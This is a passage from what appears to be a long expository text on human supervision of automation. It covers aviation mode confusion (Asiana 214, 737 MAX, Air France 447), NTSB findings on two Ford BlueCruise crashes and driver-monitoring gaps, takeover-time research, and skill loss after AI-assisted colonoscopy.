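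Formal checking is most useful before an aircraft flies, because it can find a rare sequence that no test pilot tried. Rushby and others later extended it to quantities that vary continuously, such as speed and altitude, and used it to analyze a surprise in the A320's speed protection. But the result depends on the mental model that the analyst assumes pilots have. If real pilots believe something else, a design can pass the check and still surprise them. A consistent design can also be too complicated to learn. For example, a computer can easily search the more than one million combinations of twenty independent on-off settings, but a person can't remember them all.

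### Asiana 214 and the Boeing 737 MAX

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three people died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, he was too high on the approach and selected a mode that he expected to bring the aircraft down. The autopilot was set to an altitude above the aircraft, so the aircraft started to climb instead. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles to idle. In that combination of modes, the automatic throttle went into "hold", where it stays on but no longer controls speed.

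The captain believed that the automatic throttle would keep the aircraft from flying too slowly. In some other modes, it would have re-engaged by itself to do so. The speed fell from the intended 137 knots to about 103, and the crew did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet. The Board found that the probable cause was mainly the crew's poor management of the descent and failure to watch their speed. It also found that the automation's complexity, and inadequate descriptions of it in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, had made a mode error more likely. Both parts of the finding seem right. Any pilot should check airspeed on an approach, but people come to rely on a protection in every mode when it works in most of them.

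Pilots of the 737 MAX could not form a correct mental model of its automation because Boeing had left a function called MCAS out of their manuals. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was dangerously high. It worked only when the pilot was flying by hand, relied on one sensor at a time, and could activate repeatedly. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it on Lion Air Flight 610. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before losing control, and all 189 people on board died. Indonesian investigators found that the lack of information about MCAS had made it harder for the crew to respond.

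A year later, the National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted activation and correct it. Boeing had tested this by making the nose go down without simulating the sensor failure behind it. On the accident flight, that failure also produced a stall warning and conflicting readings of speed and altitude, so the Lion Air crew had to recognise the activation among other problems that Boeing's test pilots had not faced.

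Telling pilots about MCAS might not have been enough. The night before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They knew nothing of MCAS, but they switched off the electric motor it used and completed the flight. By the time of the second accident, in Ethiopia in March 2019, Boeing had told airlines about the function. The Ethiopian pilots also switched off the motor, but they could not move the controls far enough by hand and switched it on again. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died. Before the aircraft could return to service, the Federal Aviation Administration required both simulator training for pilots and changes to MCAS. The system now compares two sensors and can activate only once each time the nose rises too high, which protects even a pilot who has forgotten the training.

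### Fewer modes, better displays and better training

Woods and Sarter give more priority to simplifying the changes between modes, especially the indirect ones, than to removing modes. Sarter and Woods counted at least five ways of changing altitude in one aircraft, and pilots used only a few of the available modes. But Woods and Sarter point out that airlines use and teach different sets of "basic" modes, so almost every mode has a customer who wants to keep it. Simplifying the changes also seems the better target because a mode that nobody selects does little harm unless the aircraft can enter it by itself.

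A clearer display would announce changes and show what will happen next. Woods and Sarter suggest a picture of the planned descent, like the moving map that already shows pilots their route. They also want automation to indicate when it is working unusually hard, for example to hold the wings level with ice on one of them, so that the crew finds out before the automation reaches its limit. They doubt that minor changes to the mode labels, or telling pilots to look at them more carefully, would help much. Adding a new alert for every past surprise could make matters worse. Too much information can add to the crew's workload, which rose for Vogl's army aviators when their assistant displayed its reasons.

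Training has to do more than supply facts. In the Los Angeles simulation, some pilots could describe how the automatic throttle worked but did not apply this to the aborted takeoff. Only 21% of pilots gave Mauro and colleagues consistently acceptable explanations of why a correctly programmed aircraft might miss an altitude restriction, compared with 83% for a much simpler surprise in which the aircraft turned too late to line up with the runway. Scores were unrelated to how long pilots had been flying, so ordinary experience doesn't close the gap either. Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching what each mode controls, where its data come from, what its target is, and what it will do on reaching or missing that target. Avi-Go, an aviation website, cites advice from the Federal Aviation Administration that pilots should fly the aircraft mentally while the autopilot is on and anticipate each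 manoeuvre. This would reveal a pilot's misunderstanding early, but it requires sustained attention, which people find hard to give a reliable machine.

Some remedies lie outside the cockpit. In about a third of the cases where Trippe and Mauro could identify a trigger, a pilot had made an error while following an air traffic control instruction. Reducing late changes to the approach might therefore prevent more surprises than adding a new display.

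Several of these researchers doubt that anyone can eliminate surprise. Mauro and colleagues argue that the automation has to be complex because the conditions it flies in are complex, and Trippe and Mauro conclude that no single measure will be enough. That argument is convincing about surprise in general, but it is a poor reason to leave any particular surprise in place. Airbus could make −3300 look different from −3.3, and Boeing could connect a second sensor, without simplifying the rest of the aircraft. Designers can remove the surprises they know about and try to give supervisors enough time to recover from the others.

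### Machines without a list of modes

Engineers define an autopilot's modes, so they can list them, label them and explain them in a manual. A system that learned its behaviour from data may have no such list. Suppose engineers trained the undersea robot on thousands of recorded repairs instead of programming its routines. A difference in lighting might cause it to turn one nut and cut another, even though the two look the same to its supervisor. The robot has in effect changed modes, but no one defined the new mode or gave it a name that a display could show.

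This weakens each of the remedies. Designers can't remove a mode they haven't identified, and instructors can't teach where it begins. The formal test described above needs a complete description of the states and what triggers each transition between them. A learned system's next action may depend on every pixel of a camera image or on everything an AI agent has read since it began a task, and a small change in either can alter that action.

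Sarter and Woods's method still works because it tests whether people can predict what the machine will do, which doesn't require a theory of how the machine works. Researchers could stop a robot at unusual moments, as Endsley froze her simulations, and ask its supervisor what it will do next. Frequent wrong answers would show that supervisors don't understand the robot well enough, even if nobody could explain why it acted as it did.

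Designers can also put explicit modes around a learned system. The robot might have one setting that only allows it to inspect the valve and another that allows it to cut, with ordinary software locking the cutter in the first. Engineers could label the settings clearly and formally verify that the lock prevents cutting while the robot is set to inspect. This check could not establish which nut the robot will choose once it is allowed to cut.

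## Over-reliance on automation that usually works

A supervisor who checks a machine and finds nothing wrong has slightly more reason to trust it and less to check it next time. After hundreds of uneventful hours, the supervisor may hardly be looking when the machine first fails. Such a supervisor may understand the machine well, unlike a pilot who is confused about modes, but still check it less than its risk of failure warrants. This is over-reliance, which Parasuraman and Victor Riley called misuse in *Humans and Automation* (1997). They contrasted it with disuse, in which people neglect useful automation, commonly because it has given false alarms.

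### Failing to check and accepting bad advice

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that over-reliance harms performance. Across two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. An automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and the participants had to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

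When people had to steer by hand and manage the fuel while monitoring an automated routine, those whose routine had constant reliability became much worse at catching its failures after about 20 minutes than those whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether the routine's reliability varied or not.

The vigilance decrement alone can't explain this result, because people with no other tasks watched for just as long and still performed well. People with other tasks seem to have attended to those instead of the steady routine, while the changing routine gave them a reason to keep looking. An employer who gives the supervisor of a reliable machine other work to fill the time may therefore make over-reliance more likely.

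Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later research in 2010 in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They distinguished complacency, the failure to check the machine, from automation bias, the tendency to let its output replace one's own judgment of the evidence. Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine did not point it out, and errors of commission, when they follow its wrong advice. The supervisor of an undersea robot might overlook a seized thread because it triggered no alert, or approve the robot's proposal to cut a nut that looks sound on camera.

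Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. They concluded that the two problems overlap because both depend on attention. A person can look at the right display and still not weigh what it shows against the machine's recommendation.

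### When it makes sense to check less

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. A supervisor with several things to watch should look least often at those that seldom go wrong, and will miss some failures even if they divide their attention perfectly. To demonstrate over-reliance, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

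For a simple case, suppose that faults in the undersea robot begin at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. Each fault costs L dollars for every hour it goes unnoticed, and each check costs k dollars of the supervisor's time. If the supervisor checks every T hours, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average. The total cost is:

cost per hour = k/T + λLT/2

This is lowest when:

T = √(2k/λL)

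If a system develops one fault every 100 hours, each fault loses $200 an hour until it is noticed, and each check costs $1, the supervisor minimizes the total cost by checking every hour. If engineers make faults 100 times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes ten hours. The average fault then goes unnoticed for five hours instead of 30 minutes. The total cost of checks and faults still falls from $2 an hour to 20 cents, although an observer might blame the supervisor for the longer delay.

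The best checking rate is different when harm comes all at once. Suppose faults occur at a rate of λ per hour, and the supervisor has B hours from the first sign of a fault to prevent a loss of C. A check is useful only if a fault began within the last B hours, so each check is worth λBC on average. The supervisor should check every B hours if that exceeds the cost of a check, and otherwise not at all.

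For example, the robot's grip might slip once in 10,000 hours, leaving the supervisor six minutes (0.1 hours) to prevent $1 million of damage. Each check is worth 0.0001 × 0.1 × $1,000,000, or $10, which is ten times its cost. The supervisor should therefore check every six minutes, even though that means about 100,000 checks for every fault. Checking once an hour would catch only one slip in ten. Rare faults can justify infrequent checks of a slow process, but they may not justify looking away from the road in a car, where there is less time to react.

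### Telling sensible sampling from over-reliance

Moray and Inagaki's objection applies to the 1993 experiment because it measured how many failures people caught, not how often they looked. To tell sensible sampling from over-reliance, a researcher needs a record of the checks, such as eye movements, and an estimate of the risk to compare them with. It also helps to see whether people check more when the risk is higher. A driver who looks at the road more often at night or in a work zone is at least responding to the danger, while one who looks equally rarely everywhere is probably relying on habit.

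A supervisor's experience can be a poor guide to the risk. If a machine has run for n hours without failing, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n an hour, at the 95% confidence level. A supervisor who has seen 1,000 trouble-free hours therefore can't rule out an average of one failure every 333 hours. It would take 30,000 trouble-free hours, or about 15 years of full-time watching, to be confident that the robot's grip slips no more than once in 10,000 hours on average. Even then, the evidence would cover only the conditions in which the robot had worked.

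A supervisor may also check only as often as suits them, because someone else would bear most of the harm from a missed error.

### The Tempe crash

Even someone whose only job is to watch a machine can rely dangerously on its past performance. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at night when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. The test operator had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

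The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in 2019 that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little to counter their complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

### Two crashes with Ford BlueCruise

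Ordinary customers have to do a similar job in partly automated cars, without an employer to supervise them. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes eight days apart in 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, hit a stationary car. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, but they must keep watching the road.

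| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9:48 p.m. | 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| Longest possible view of the stopped car | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds |
| Recorded gaze in the last 5 seconds | On the road for 1 second | On the windshield throughout |
| Last warning to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
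| Braking or evasive steering | None, by driver or car | None, by driver or car |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen for a total of four seconds and at the road for one, never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. Taking into account two earlier warnings for looking away, the NTSB calculated that his eyes were off the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road."

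Brief glances like his are particularly unreliable when drivers don't expect trouble. The NTSB cites a 2022 experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues in which people watched short clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed 57% of the hazards, even though these were sudden and obvious. The San Antonio driver's task was harder because he had to notice that a car in a lightly used lane was not moving. But the road was lit, the stopped Honda probably had lights showing, and another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it. The NTSB found that he'd had an adequate opportunity to respond and attributed his failure to distraction and over-reliance.

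Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, because the sensors might mistake a sign or bridge for a vehicle and make the car brake needlessly. A separate emergency braking system could operate at higher speeds, but only if the radar and camera together gave it high confidence that there was a hazard. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence for a stationary car at night and at highway speed.

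Having the cruise control ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph was a reasonable way to limit false alarms, but it left one of the most dangerous situations to the driver. A driver could follow moving traffic for thousands of miles and learn little about how the system handled stationary vehicles. The San Antonio car had covered 11,970 miles. Even if every mile had been a trouble-free test of BlueCruise, that record would be consistent with an average of one failure every 4,000 miles. The NTSB thought the driver understood the system's limitations, yet the owner's manual did not mention this one. He was still responsible for watching the road, but he had no good basis for judging how much he could safely relax.

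The two Ford drivers had minor injuries, while the three people who died had been in or beside the stopped cars.

### Alcohol and speed in Philadelphia

The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about over-reliance because the driver was impaired. A hospital sample taken about three and a half hours after the crash contained alcohol, and the NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol level when she crashed was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. Another test found the active ingredient of cannabis, which could have worsened the effect of the alcohol, but the result was hard to interpret because the sampling time wasn't recorded.

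She was probably also using a phone. An image from two seconds before impact shows her facing forward and holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, but investigators could not examine the phone for other activity. The NTSB named alcohol impairment and distraction as the probable cause, and linked the distraction to over-reliance on BlueCruise. Drunk drivers using phones also crash cars without automation, so it's impossible to say how much BlueCruise affected her behaviour.

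The car was not equipped to recognise her condition while BlueCruise was steering. Its camera system checked only for distraction. Ford's separate system for detecting drowsiness relied on variations in the driver's steering, so it worked only when the driver steered by hand.

At the Ford's speed of 71 mph, the curve and crest of the road gave its driver at most five seconds' view of the stopped cars, compared with 7.9 seconds at the posted 45 mph. Another car had swerved around them just ahead of the Ford and may have hidden them for part of that time. That car's driver then lost control and hit the barriers, which suggests that even someone who saw the danger had difficulty avoiding it. The NTSB's finding that the Ford driver had an adequate opportunity to respond is therefore less secure here than in San Antonio, and it relies partly on the extra time she would have had at the legal speed.

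BlueCruise did not require drivers to use the car's speed-limit function, which drivers could set to allow 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB listed Ford's poor integration of the two systems as a contributing factor. It asked Ford to limit speeding under BlueCruise and to prevent drivers from using it with emergency braking switched off, although neither driver had switched the braking off.

Better automatic braking could also have reduced the reliance on the driver. A US standard that takes effect for most new cars in September 2029 will require automatic braking to avoid a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph and to activate at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph could slow to about 39 mph before impact if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. According to one crash study, that drop in speed would cut the risk of serious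 or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

### How a car monitors its driver

Because people over-rely on partial automation, carmakers use automation to supervise the supervisor. A driver monitoring system estimates where the driver is looking and intervenes if they look away for too long. The system in the two Fords worked as follows:

1. A camera on the steering column filmed the driver's face, and software estimated the direction of gaze from the eyes and head.
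2. The software assigned the gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the instrument panel, the central screen or a side window. Only the front windshield counted as attentive.
3. A timer measured how long the driver looked elsewhere without a break. After five seconds, the system classified the driver as distracted.
4. The car displayed a warning and sounded a chime. If the driver was looking at the instrument panel, it displayed the warning first and added the chime three seconds later. If the driver still did not look up, it added a continuous sound and a vibration.
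5. If none of this worked, the car braked to about 6 mph or to a stop.

Some systems also lock drivers out of the automation for a time if they have ignored the warnings. The sequence the NTSB describes for Ford ends with braking.

The San Antonio crash exposed a fault in the timer. A glance at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds normally reset it to zero. In the final five seconds, each of the driver's glances was long enough to reset the timer but too short for him to recognise the danger. The system recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, although he spent four of those five seconds looking at the screen. In principle, a driver could keep looking away for 4.9 seconds and glancing up for 0.2 without ever receiving a warning, despite looking at the road only about 4% of the time.

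The Philadelphia crash exposed a fault in the gaze zones. The system inferred what the driver was looking at from the direction of her gaze, but its camera could not see an object between the top of the steering wheel and the windshield. Investigators tested this in a stationary Mach-E with a driver of similar height and position. When he looked at a phone, held upright or sideways, the system classified him as looking through the windshield. When he looked at a marker on top of the wheel with no phone there, it correctly classified his gaze as off the road.

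This test shows that the Philadelphia driver could have looked at a phone without triggering a warning, though it doesn't prove what she was looking at. The system recorded "high" confidence that she was attentive throughout the last five seconds, but that rating presumably measured how well it had located her gaze, not whether she had noticed the road.

Tests by Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of cars sold in Europe, show that both faults are avoidable. The table compares Euro NCAP's October 2025 requirements for detecting distraction with Ford's system.

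| Behaviour | Ford's system in the crashes | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not added together | Detected when they total 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated looks |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Counted as looking ahead | Detected as phone use |

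The San Antonio driver looked away from the road for 14 to 20 seconds, more than Euro NCAP allows in total for repeated glances. A system that met the requirement might still not have warned him in time, because any two-second look at the road would have restarted the count, though his 0.2-second glances at the road just before the crash were too short to do so.

### Restoring attention or only its appearance

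Monitoring systems can make drivers look up, but they didn't keep the two Ford drivers' attention on the road. Both drivers received a warning in the last 30 seconds, and the system then detected their eyes on the road again. The San Antonio driver returned to the screen, even after a second warning. The Philadelphia driver probably looked at her phone while holding it where the system would count her as attentive. The NTSB believed she held it there to avoid further warnings, although it never interviewed her.

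Studies of everyday driving also suggest that prompts have a short effect. In 2025 research cited by the NTSB, Mueller and colleagues followed drivers whose partly automated cars required hands on the wheel. Drivers received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. Drivers who went back to supervising continuously after a warning would not have needed another so soon. The warnings may still have shortened some lapses, but the average doesn't measure that.

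Improving automation can make it harder to supervise. Reagan and colleagues (2025) compared successive systems from the same carmaker and found that drivers did considerably more activities unrelated to driving with later versions, which could steer for longer without interruption. This fits the idea that people check a machine less as it gives them less reason to, though it doesn't show whether drivers checked less than the risk warranted.

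The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, and the magazine *Consumer Reports* both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other systems, but their ratings of some vehicles differed. Such tests can show whether a car detects a staged glance or a dummy phone, but not whether a driver who responds to the warning would then notice a stopped car. A camera also can't reliably detect mind-wandering, which Dewis and colleagues linked to missed targets.

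Crash reports have the opposite weakness, because investigators never see the crashes that a warning prevented. Official US figures don't solve this problem, and they also depend on how manufacturers learn of crashes. Tesla accounted for about 85% of the Level 2 crashes that manufacturers reported between July 2021 and December 2025, largely because its cars transmit crash data automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB. On the available evidence, monitoring works well at correcting long looks away from the road but much less well at keeping drivers engaged.

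The NTSB wants US regulators to require systems that count repeated glances and detect phones in the line of sight. The European Union has already made distraction warnings compulsory, extending the rule to all new cars in July 2026. These measures should close the gaps that the two crashes exposed, and drivers would have to look at the road more to avoid warnings.

Another approach is to leave the driver something to do. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura, whose work the NTSB also cites, found that drivers stayed more engaged when they shared the steering with a system that followed the centre of the lane less precisely. Drivers could perceive its small errors, which discouraged them from over-relying on it. The changing reliability in Parasuraman's experiment may have helped his participants similarly. This only works with systems that require hands on the wheel, so a carmaker would have to give up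 the hands-free driving that customers pay for.

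## Taking back control in time

Even an attentive supervisor can act too late. A takeover prevents harm only if the supervisor can complete four steps within the time budget:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ time budget

The time budget runs from the first sign of a problem to the last moment at which action can prevent harm. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, that moment comes well before the car reaches it, because the car needs distance to stop. If the driver can see the obstacle from distance d, and the car is travelling at speed v and can brake at a steady rate a, then:

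time budget = (d − v²/2a) ÷ v

At 70 mph (31.3 metres per second), a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 70 metres to stop. If the obstacle becomes visible at 150 metres, the driver has 80 metres, or about 2.6 seconds, before braking must begin. At 45 mph the driver would have 6 seconds. At 70 mph on a wet road that reduced braking to 4 m/s², the driver would have only 0.9 seconds.

Researchers studying takeovers in cars usually measure the time budget up to the collision, which would give the first driver 4.8 seconds instead of 2.6. *A method to assess the safety implications of authority transitions* criticises this approach for leaving out the time needed to carry out the manoeuvre, and proposes a "safe time budget" that accounts for braking. The experiments below use the longer count, so their drivers had less time to think than the reported time budgets.

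### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the car's request, or the hazard's appearance, to the driver's first response, such as braking, steering or pressing a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, slightly more than the driver in the example has. In urgent situations it was 2.25 seconds, which would leave that driver about 0.3 seconds to spare.

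Average takeover times in individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Takeover time therefore reflects how quickly people choose to respond as well as how quickly they can. The table shows which factors changed takeover time most in studies that compared two conditions directly.

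| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Having eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | +1.19 seconds |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 second |
| A request with sound instead of a visual signal alone (few studies) | −1.41 seconds |

The effect of repetition is a reason to distrust the overall average. Most of the studies tested the same people in several conditions, and participants who have already had one request to take over know that another may come. A driver on a real motorway might go months without one.

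Nearly all of the experiments also took place in simulators, where a slow response is harmless. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, so real drivers are not necessarily slower than those in simulators. Liang and colleagues found that experimenters often give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over, but recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies they compared, the recommended time exceeded the typical takeover time by 6 seconds on average.

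### Why the slowest drivers matter most

Suppose that 90 out of 100 drivers take over in two seconds and the other ten take nine. Their average is 2.7 seconds, which is close to Zhang's and well within a seven-second budget, but the ten slower drivers reach the obstacle before they respond. If all 100 took four seconds, the average would be slower but everyone would respond in time.

Real takeover times have a similar distribution, with most drivers responding quickly and a few taking much longer. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite an experiment in which individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. Zhang and colleagues warn that outliers determine the risk of collision, and that an accident may result from an extreme case such as a driver asleep at the wheel. Their analysis used average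 times, which can't capture such cases, so they declined to recommend a safe time budget from it. Conditions with higher averages did have more variation (a correlation of 0.82), so the average gives some indication of how slow the slowest responses are. But the published averages omit people who never responded, which makes drivers look faster than they are.

### Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road

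A takeover time records when a driver first acts, which may be before the driver understands what is happening. Liang and colleagues note that the time people need to get their hands and feet into position hardly varies between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Working out what to do takes longer in some situations than in others, and a sensor in the steering wheel can't detect when the driver has finished.

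In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues showed on a test track that drivers can watch the road and still fail to take back control in time. Drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automation did not respond to. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. These drivers said they had expected the car to deal with it.

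Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, found that requiring hands on the wheel made no difference to how drivers responded to an obstacle. Drivers with high trust in the automation tended to respond later. The drivers who crashed had perceived the obstacle but were wrong about what would happen next, which is a failure at Endsley's third level of situation awareness.

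Drivers did much better when the car told them to take over. In *It's about time!*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) repeated the test with a car that did not need supervision. Its drivers could read or use a phone until a tone and a message asked them to take over, either 9 or 18 seconds before they would reach the stationary object. They had to hold down two buttons to switch off the automation, and a voice then told them to drive. None of the 33 drivers hit the object, although it came into clear view only three seconds before they would have reached it. Those warned earlier started braking sooner, often before they could see the object clearly.

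With only 33 drivers, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 9%. The participants were also Volvo employees who knew that a request could come at any time. More importantly, the experimenters knew where the object was. A car that fails to detect an obstacle can't issue a request, which leaves its driver in the same position as the 76 drivers in the earlier experiment.

Danger may also continue to grow after the driver has taken over. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of partly automated cars on real roads. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was closing on a vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time left before a collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, this minimum came an average of about 1.2 seconds after the automation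 switched off. A gap keeps shrinking until braking has matched the two speeds, so this doesn't show that the drivers handled the situation badly. But a driver who has taken over is not yet safe, and emergency braking should remain available throughout.

### Air France 447

Pilots at cruising altitude usually have more time than drivers, but the extra time helps only if they can work out what has gone wrong. On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French investigation agency, BEA, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

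Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust did too. The flight controls switched to a backup mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The captain had left to rest about eight minutes earlier, so two copilots were in charge.

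| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One copilot takes the controls and starts to raise the nose |
| 5 seconds | A stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says, "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins |
| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree, and the aircraft reaches its highest point, about 38,000 feet |
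| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The disconnection alarm was much easier to notice than the faulty speed readings, so the crew first learned that the autopilot had disconnected, but not why. The aircraft rolled to the right. The copilot at the controls corrected with large, rapid stick movements and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, losing speed.

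BEA attributes the force of the pilot's first movements to startle, an involuntary reaction to a sudden event that can disrupt thought and movement. It considers surprise normal for any crew, but thinks a lack of practical training in hand-flying at high altitude made the reaction worse. Startle is a less convincing explanation of why he kept pulling. BEA suggests several other possibilities, including that he was absorbed in stopping the roll or still wanted to climb out of the cloud, as he had before the failure.

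The crew then received cues that pointed to opposite problems. The stall warning was correct, and the aircraft was shaking, as aircraft do near a stall. But the pilot may have taken the shaking and the noise of the air as signs of flying too fast. A fault display gave a maximum speed but no minimum, and it did not state that the airspeed readings were unreliable. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the main display, reappeared and at times indicated that he should raise the nose. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds, which may have made the stall warning harder to take in. The pilot applied full thrust, as if for a stall, and later reduced it, as if for excessive speed.

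The stall warning then became misleading. It stopped soon after the captain returned because the measured speeds had become invalid, even though the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the copilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

The pilots had over four minutes between the autopilot's disconnection and impact, but far less time in which they could have saved the aircraft. The continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the disconnection, and pilots are supposed to react to it within a few seconds. BEA judged that, about two minutes after the disconnection, only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation might have recovered. The autopilot had left the aircraft in level flight, but the crew then climbed, losing speed that would have given them longer to think.

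Investigators can't know what the pilots were thinking, so they inferred much of this explanation from recorded voices and control movements. It is more credible because other crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise also tended to doubt the stall warning. None of those crews carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. They survived, so the failure was manageable, but a safety plan that depended on pilots recognising the failure and recalling the right procedure was weak.

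### Skills that fade and skills never learned

The accident report on Air France 447, a popular example of pilots forgetting how to fly, points at least as much to skills the pilots had hardly practised. The copilot at the controls had flown 368 hours in the previous six months but made only 16 landings. Long flights give pilots many hours of experience but few chances to fly by hand, especially at cruising altitude. Both copilots had practised a loss of airspeed readings in a simulator a few months earlier, but the exercise did not include the stream of fault messages they faced over the Atlantic.

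For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots for skill loss in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying the amount of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while supervising the automation seemed to retain these abilities better.

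Bainbridge had expected both kinds of skill to deteriorate. Casner's results support her more strongly on diagnosis than on manual control. However, his team did not test the same pilots before their years of automated flying, so some may never have been good at these tasks. Bainbridge argued that diagnosis might suffer because people retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often, and develop it only by acting on it and seeing the result. A supervisor who only watches a machine solve problems gets neither kind of practice.

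A Polish study suggested that doctors might lose a skill within months of starting to use AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on colonoscopy video. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, when doctors used AI for some patients and not others. The share of these examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

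The drop is large enough to matter to patients, but the study can't show that AI caused it. It compared different patients at different times, and the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The centres also became much busier, carrying out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the first. Even with AI, the detection rate in the second period was 25.3%, below the earlier unassisted rate. Unless AI was making doctors worse while they used it, this suggests that something else had changed, such as the mix of patients or the time available for each.

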